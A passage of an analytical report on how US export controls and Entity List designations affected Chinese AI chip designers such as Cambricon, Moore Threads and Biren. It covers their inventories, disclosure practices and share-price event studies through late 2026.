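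| Share written down | 4.4% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| Share backed by orders | 5.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 6.8% |

In a comparison with other chip companies, Cambricon put the increase in the first nine months of 2022 at 33 per cent. According to a note under the comparison, that percentage compares a September figure after write-downs with a December figure before them. Measured consistently, the increase is 55 per cent before write-downs or 47 per cent after them.

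The next step is to estimate how long the stock could last. Cambricon's core revenue in 2021 was 719 million yuan and its gross margin was 62.39 per cent, so the goods it sold cost:

719 × (1 − 0.6239) ≈ 270 million yuan

At that rate, inventory of 492.5 million yuan would last about 22 months. This is an upper limit because some of the inventory was hard to sell and Cambricon's computing clusters also contain equipment from other companies. Still, Cambricon could have lost its foundry in December 2022 and reported fairly normal sales for some time afterwards.

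In September 2022, Cambricon did not have a large stockpile of wafers. Its untreated wafers were worth only 11 million yuan, about 2 per cent of its total stock, and it had held nearly all of them for more than six months. Its stock of memory chips had grown from 29 million to 82 million yuan in nine months, as the company prepared for a new data-centre product. Another 120 million yuan of goods was with contractors for processing.

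Some of the rise came from weak sales. Cambricon held 50 million yuan of finished Siyuan 220 chips, which go into devices outside data centres, because its main customer for them had ordered less than expected. It expected revenue from that product line to fall from 175 million yuan in 2021 to about 37 million in 2022. A reader who saw only the totals might have blamed export controls for both the unsold chips and the lost revenue.

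Comparing a company with others helps, but the result depends on which companies are chosen. In mid-2022 Cambricon had written down 11.4 per cent of its inventory, against an average of 4.7 per cent at the companies it first chose. It then added three chip companies that, like Cambricon, treat inventory as suspect after six months, and their average was 10.3 per cent. Rockchip, which designs chips for consumer devices, more than doubled its inventory in the first nine months of 2022, so stockpiling alone is weak evidence of a company's exposure to the Entity List.

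Hygon's inventory rose from 195 million yuan at the end of 2020 to 1.143 billion a year later, two and a half years after it was added to the Entity List. Almost 99 per cent of that inventory was less than a year old, and Hygon had written down only 1.6 per cent, so old, unsellable chips can't explain the increase. Hygon may have been building a reserve or preparing for much higher sales, and it described demand as strong.

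Gross margin can also change for reasons unrelated to a designation. Cambricon's fell by three percentage points in 2021, before its designation, because the company sold more of its cheaper Siyuan 220 line. Comparing margins within one product line avoids much of this problem.

Cambricon's figures from September 2022 are a baseline for later reports. If inventory shrinks while sales hold steady, the company may be using up its reserve. If inventory and prepayments then rise together, it has probably found a supplier willing to take its orders. High-volume sales of a new product are stronger evidence of this, because a company can't produce one for long from old wafers.

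Under its advanced-process project, Cambricon planned to develop a 5-nanometre chip between 2023 and 2025 and reach full sales in 2026. If the investor Miao Tianyi is right that Cambricon moved to Chinese production lines and that those lines are limited to roughly 7 nanometres, the plan to rely on TSMC failed, and the February 2023 reassurance about product development looks too optimistic. Cambricon could still prosper, since a designer can sell many chips made on an older process.

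### The case for and against withholding names

In its December 2022 filings, Cambricon named its main suppliers but identified several customers only by letter. "Company A" accounted for 75 per cent of revenue from the Siyuan 220 line in 2021 and 90 per cent in the first nine months of 2022. Cambricon said that this customer had stocked up during the chip shortage and was now using up its stock. Investors could not check this against Company A's accounts, even though the fall in its orders explained most of the line's collapse.

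The case for secrecy is stronger when the withheld name is a supplier's. A company that supplies a designated chipmaker may face questions from BIS, which has designated companies for obtaining equipment for SMIC. Competitors could also use the name to bid for the supplier's production capacity. If a supplier withdraws after being named in a filing, the shareholders the disclosure was meant to help will bear part of the loss.

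But for a fabless company under footnote 4, the foundry's identity may be the most important fact in the report. 寒武纪 had named TSMC in its prospectus, so anyone who read BIS's notice five days later could see that the designation threatened its wafer supply. They would have learned almost nothing from a code name such as "Supplier A". Code names can also hide that several designers depend on the same Chinese production line.

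A company can reduce the harm to investors without naming its foundries. It could state what share of its wafers comes from foundries in China, how many foundries it uses and how long its supply contracts run. Investors could then judge much of the risk, and BIS would learn little about which companies to pursue.

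## Measuring how share prices responded

Even when a company withholds its foundry's name, investors have to decide what its shares are worth, so the price change after a new US control is some evidence of how much harm they expect. But chip shares often move several per cent in a day for other reasons, so researchers use event studies to estimate how much of the change the news caused.

### How an event study works

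The event day is normally the first Shanghai session after the news. BIS publishes its rules during the working day in Washington, when the Shanghai exchange is closed, so the event day usually falls one calendar day later. The study then subtracts what the share would probably have done anyway, and the sector's return on the same day is the simplest estimate of that:

abnormal return = company's return − sector's return

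If a share falls 8 per cent while its sector falls 5 per cent, its abnormal return is −3 percentage points, assuming the share normally moves one for one with the sector. If it usually moves 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the sector, the expected fall is 7.5 per cent and the abnormal return is only −0.5 percentage points.

Subtracting the sector's return from a company's shows whether the company did worse than other chip companies, but also removes any damage the control did to all of them. Subtracting the broad market's return instead keeps that damage in, along with the effects of any other news about chips.

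If news of a designation leaks, share prices can move before the chosen event day. BIS designated SMIC on Friday 18 December 2020. The following Monday, SMIC's shares were down about 2.5 per cent in Shanghai during trading, but 阿思达克's *中芯(00981.HK)曾续跌半成失19元 遭美列实体名单不利10纳米或以下产能研发* describes the fall in Hong Kong as a continuation of Friday's weakness. Measuring only Monday's price change would miss any reaction before the announcement.

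The STAR Market's daily price limit can hide part of a fall. On 10 October 2022 the Shanghai shares of the toolmaker ACM Research fell by the 20 per cent limit, while those of its American parent, which have no such limit, fell 26 per cent in early New York trading, according to Advisor Perspectives' *US Chipmakers Stocks Join Global Rout as Biden Expands Curbs* (2022). When a share closes at its limit, researchers have to include the following sessions in the measurement until it trades freely again.

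### What published studies have found

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), studied the suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS had designated by the end of 2023. It treated the earliest press report of each designation as the event, usually 1 to 13 days before the effective date, and added up abnormal returns from five sessions before the event to five sessions after.

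Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 per cent on average over those 11 sessions, and American suppliers lost 2.70 per cent, probably because investors expected Chinese suppliers to take over orders that American companies could no longer fill. The draft covers 74 Chinese companies that had supplied a customer before it was designated, and a conference poster on the same project reports 160 American ones. The sample spans many industries, and a large share of the American suppliers are in it because of one event, Huawei's designation in May 2019.

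The event study doesn't cover the designated companies' own shares. Only 46 companies in the data were already trading in mainland China when BIS designated them, and BIS often designates several on the same day, so there are few separate events to study.

Studies of company accounts differ on how much designation harms companies. Liu and colleagues found that designated companies spent more on research and that their return on assets did not change significantly. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), who tried to build the largest possible sample, found that designation significantly reduced revenue, employment and assets. These findings can both be true if companies large enough to trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen cope better than smaller ones.

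### Four rounds of controls

| First Shanghai session | Sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2022 | −5.27% | Cambricon down more than 8%; the toolmaker AMEC nearly 20% |
| 16 December 2022 | Chip designers −1.4% over the week | Cambricon −6% at the opening |
| 18 October 2023 | – | Moore Threads and Biren not yet trading |
| 3 December 2024 | – | Naura −3.93%; Empyrean −1.97% (both in Shenzhen) |

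The October 2022 session has the fullest data. Nikkei Asia's *China chip sector shares tumble on US export curbs* gives Cambricon's closing fall, and the Hong Kong financial site 財華香港網 gives the sector's. Subtracting the sector's fall from Cambricon's gives an abnormal return of about −3 percentage points. Cambricon was not yet on the Entity List, so this abnormal return was a response to the new controls on AI chips and foreign foundries.

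The sector's fall is harder to attribute to the export controls. Mainland markets had been closed for a week's holiday, during which AMD cut its revenue forecast from 6.7 billion dollars to 5.6 billion and Samsung reported a 32 per cent fall in operating profit. The main American chip index had dropped 6.1 per cent on the Friday. Shanghai investors reacted to all of this news in the same session.

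Chip shares also recovered much of the fall within the week. The brokerage report *台积电明年继续推进扩产* (潘, 程 and 骆, 2022) shows the Shenwan semiconductor index, a standard measure of the sector, down only 1.43 per cent over the week. The broad market rose 2.77 per cent, so chip shares still lagged it by about 4 percentage points. Chip designers gained 7.5 per cent, which suggests that the lasting losses were elsewhere, probably among the toolmakers that had fallen furthest on the Monday.

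Cambricon's own designation should be the best test, but there is little evidence on it. BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) came out on 15 December, which makes 16 December the event day. *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (Alper, 2022) reports a 6 per cent fall at the start of trading, but the shares could have recovered or fallen further by the close. The table's figure for chip designers, from *大陆晶圆代工 2023* (潘, 骆 and 程, 2022), covers five sessions. Subtracting that weekly return from Cambricon's opening fall would be meaningless, but designers lost little over the week, so a sector-wide slump is unlikely to have caused the fall.

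Other news could also have affected the share price. Reuters had reported two days earlier that BIS would designate the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker SMEE, so investors already knew that a new batch was coming. Cambricon published the board notice about its smaller share sale on 16 December too. A smaller sale dilutes existing shareholders less but leaves less money for new chips, so the notice could have moved the price either way.

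Neither Moore Threads' nor Biren's shares were trading when BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) took effect in October 2023, so share prices can't be used to measure how investors valued their designation.

The AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024) gives December 2024 share-price falls for the toolmaker Naura and the design-software company Empyrean. These are raw returns, so they don't separate the two companies' moves from the sector's. Li (2024) writes in *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies* that Reuters had reported part of the plan on 1 December, so a careful study would start with the session on 2 December. On 3 December China restricted mineral exports to the United States, and four Chinese trade associations urged companies to be careful about buying American chips, an appeal that was good news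 for Chinese chip designers.

### Working through 25 November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the Shenwan semiconductor index fell 7.02 per cent. Subtracting that from each company's return gives:

| Company | Designated | Share price | Abnormal return, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | Yes | −3.10% | +3.92 |
| SMIC | Yes | −3.56% | +3.46 |
| Cambricon | Yes | −6.40% | +0.62 |
| Moore Threads | Yes | −6.69% | +0.33 |
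| Enflame | Reported as not designated | −8.16% | −1.14 |
| MetaX | No designation found | −11.15% | −4.13 |

The four designated companies beat the index by an average of 2.1 points, while the other two trailed it by 2.6. That fits the view that investors had already priced in the designated companies' loss of foreign foundries, so the November rule did them little further harm.

Hong Kong shares showed the opposite pattern. Biren, designated in 2023, fell 24.71 per cent, while Iluvatar, reportedly not designated, fell 18.51 per cent. Miao Tianyi told 财经杂志 that Biren had repeatedly sold new shares at a discount. There was also a rumour, which Biren denied, that its next chip had disappointed and might need a redesign. The discounted sales and the rumour may explain Biren's fall, but an analysis that allows for them must also allow for each Shanghai company's own news.

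The falls in the two undesignated companies in the table also don't match their exposure to foreign foundries. Miao considers Enflame among the most exposed and MetaX much less so, yet MetaX fell further. One possible reason is that investors sold MetaX ahead of 17 December, when 10.9 million shares held by its original shareholders were due to become tradable. Those shares were worth about 3.6 billion yuan at the closing price of 328.98 yuan.

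Hygon and SMIC account for most of the designated group's advantage, and their shares may simply be steadier. If SMIC usually moves half as much as the sector, its expected fall was 3.51 per cent, almost exactly its actual fall. Some support comes from October 2022, when Horwitz and Xue (2022), in *China tech shares sink as US export curbs raise chip sector hurdles*, reported that SMIC was down 3.8 per cent and a chip index nearly 6. But SMIC was already designated then, so its smaller fall could reflect either its designation or a steadier share price. The advantages of Cambricon and Moore Threads, at well under a percentage point, are too small to mean much for shares this volatile.

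Six companies also provide less evidence than six independent ones would, because their shares tend to move together. Liu and colleagues use a statistical test that corrects for this with a factor based on 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of companies and ρ is the average correlation between their returns. With six companies and a correlation of 0.3, that expression equals 2.5, so the six provide about as much information as 2.4 independent companies.

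The date is a bigger problem. BIS published the rule on 16 November, so the event day was 17 November, and 25 November was the seventh trading session, counting from that day. On the morning of 18 November, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Biren were rising, which Yicai linked to higher rental prices for Nvidia's processors. Rumours that Samsung was investigating Chinese customers began that evening. Moore Threads then fell to 258 yuan on 23 November, its lowest price since listing, and recovered to about 284 yuan the next day before losing 6.69 per cent on 25 November.

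Investors were also worried that companies were building too much computing capacity for AI. That would explain why the selling spread to businesses that should gain if designers bring production home. The design-software company Primarius fell 17.57 per cent and the test-equipment maker AccoTest fell 10.28 per cent. Hygon had already lost almost 25 per cent in October, before the rule existed. The 25 November figures are therefore weak evidence that investors had priced in the loss of foreign foundries. Footnote 4 already required a licence, which is a better reason to believe they had.

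### Pricing domestic substitution

US controls can also raise a Chinese chipmaker's share price. If customers can't buy Nvidia's best processors, they have to buy more Chinese ones. Investors call this domestic substitution, and Cambricon is its best-known example.

| Cambricon | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion yuan | 1.174 | 6.497 |
| Growth in revenue | 65.56% | 453.21% |
| Net profit, billion yuan | −0.452 | 2.059 |

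寒武纪's *2024年年度报告* (2025) and *2025年年度报告* (2026) show that its sales rose to five and a half times their previous level in one year. The company had been designated and lacked ordinary access to TSMC, but it had found enough manufacturing capacity to support that growth.

Cambricon's shares rose 108 per cent between the start of 2025 and 4 December, according to Wallstreetcn's *Reports indicate that the production of AI chips is expected to double* (2025). A bank's target price of 2,000 yuan was 46 per cent above the market price, which implies that the shares traded at about 1,370 yuan that day. At that price, the company's roughly 422 million shares were worth about 578 billion yuan, or 89 times its 2025 revenue and 280 times its profit. Such a valuation depends mostly on future growth. In August 2025, Cambricon had warned in a stock exchange notice that its share price might have moved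 away from its fundamentals. It forecast revenue of 5 to 7 billion yuan for the year, and the actual figure fell within that range.

Cambricon's shares closed at 907.90 yuan on 25 November 2026, but that price can't be compared directly with 1,370 yuan. In its 2025 report, the company proposed issuing bonus shares, which divide its value among more shares. Issuing four new shares for every ten, for instance, would lower the price by 29 per cent without any shareholder losing money. Comparisons over longer periods need prices adjusted for such changes.

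Cambricon's shares also soared long before its sales did. Wei (2023) reported in *Cambricon’s Shares Fall as One More Investor Cut Stake in Chinese Chipmaker* that they rose 357 per cent between the start of 2023 and 28 April, within five months of the company's designation. General enthusiasm for AI after the release of ChatGPT explains that rise better than orders lost by Nvidia. Cambricon's revenue had grown 1.1 per cent in 2022, and the company closed its automotive business and laid off staff in the first half of 2023. By late September the shares had lost 49 per cent of their peak value.

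Flotation gains are even harder to connect with US controls. Moore Threads sold its shares at 114.28 yuan each and raised 8 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *China's largest STAR Market IPO of 2025, Moore Threads, Goes Public* (2025). The shares closed their first day about 425 per cent higher, at roughly 600 yuan. (魏's figure of 468.8 per cent is the gain at the opening.) On 25 November 2026 the price was 265 yuan, which was 132 per cent above the offer price but 56 per cent below the first close.

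Moore Threads' first-day gain mainly measures how far its issue price was below what other investors would pay. The company sold only about 70 million shares, and its original shareholders could not sell theirs immediately, so few shares were available to meet strong demand. MetaX was not on the Entity List and still rose 693 per cent on its first day, which makes it difficult to attribute Moore Threads' gain to its designation.

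### Protected demand and scarce capacity

Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments in China fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, 21 percentage points lower than in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by 魏. Other suppliers shipped about 1.3 million of the total 2.008 million cards. Nvidia's share of revenue may well be higher than its share of shipments because its chips tend to cost more.

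Chinese designers don't benefit equally. Shipments of graphics processors, which Moore Threads and MetaX make, fell 26 per cent to 991,000, while shipments of other AI accelerators, including Cambricon's, rose nearly 80 per cent to 1.016 million. Customers are also buying more chips for running AI models than for training them, and chips for running models can have much lower margins. Iluvatar's gross margin was 35.6 per cent on these chips and 64.5 per cent on training chips.

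A chip designer whose orders double can't double its sales if its allocation of wafers stays the same, though it may charge more per chip. The brokerage CITIC Securities thinks limits on foreign production may hold back the supply of Chinese AI chips in the short term. It expects supply to grow later if Chinese companies make progress in advanced production, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If those expectations change, share prices can fall despite strong sales growth. Biren's revenue grew almost 21-fold in the first half of 2026, to 1.236 billion yuan, but by 25 November its shares were more than 80 per cent below their June high.

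Foundries, toolmakers and packaging companies are in a different position because they sell scarce capacity or help to build it. On 30 November 2026, three STAR-listed companies rose by the maximum 20 per cent: the packaging-materials supplier HHCK, the lithography-equipment maker Circuit Fabology and the packaging company SJ Semiconductor. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) attributes the rally to hopes that the US restrictions would increase demand for Chinese chips.

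The rally is consistent with the gains Liu and colleagues found among Chinese suppliers, but its timing again makes it hard to attribute to the rule. It began two weeks after BIS published the rule and only three trading sessions after shares across the supply chain slumped. Investors had also heard that Huawei might raise monthly output of its newest AI chips from tens of thousands to more than 100,000. Such news could raise the share prices of packaging companies and toolmakers without any change in US law.

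### Nvidia's access as a further test

If share prices include a premium for protected demand, shares in Chinese chip designers should fall relative to the sector when Washington lets Nvidia sell more to China and rise when it blocks sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. During trading in Hong Kong on 16 December, shares in SMIC were down 3.79 per cent and those in the foundry Hua Hong were down 2.97 per cent. Zhitong Finance's *Chip stocks continue to weaken* (2025) linked the falls to the decision.

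Share prices moved in the expected direction, but the announcement was already eight days old by then. The report also covers foundries and other chip companies rather than AI chip designers, and it gives raw returns. A better test would compare Cambricon's return with the sector's in the 9 December trading session.

Twelve days earlier, on 4 December, Cambricon's shares rose from a loss of nearly 3 per cent to a gain of 2.75 per cent after a report that the company would greatly increase output to fill the gap left by Nvidia. The rise seems to reflect the same premium, though a bank had also raised its rating of the shares that day. Cambricon denied the report that night, so the next session's prices would show how much of the gain had depended on it.

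The November 2026 rule is harder to use because it affects Chinese designers in opposite ways. Its limits on remote computing should increase demand for Chinese chips, while its foundry provisions make some of those chips harder to produce. The foundry provisions mostly affect undesignated designers, so the difference between designated and undesignated designers' returns on 17 and 18 November, before the Samsung rumour spread, would be a better test than their returns on the 25th.
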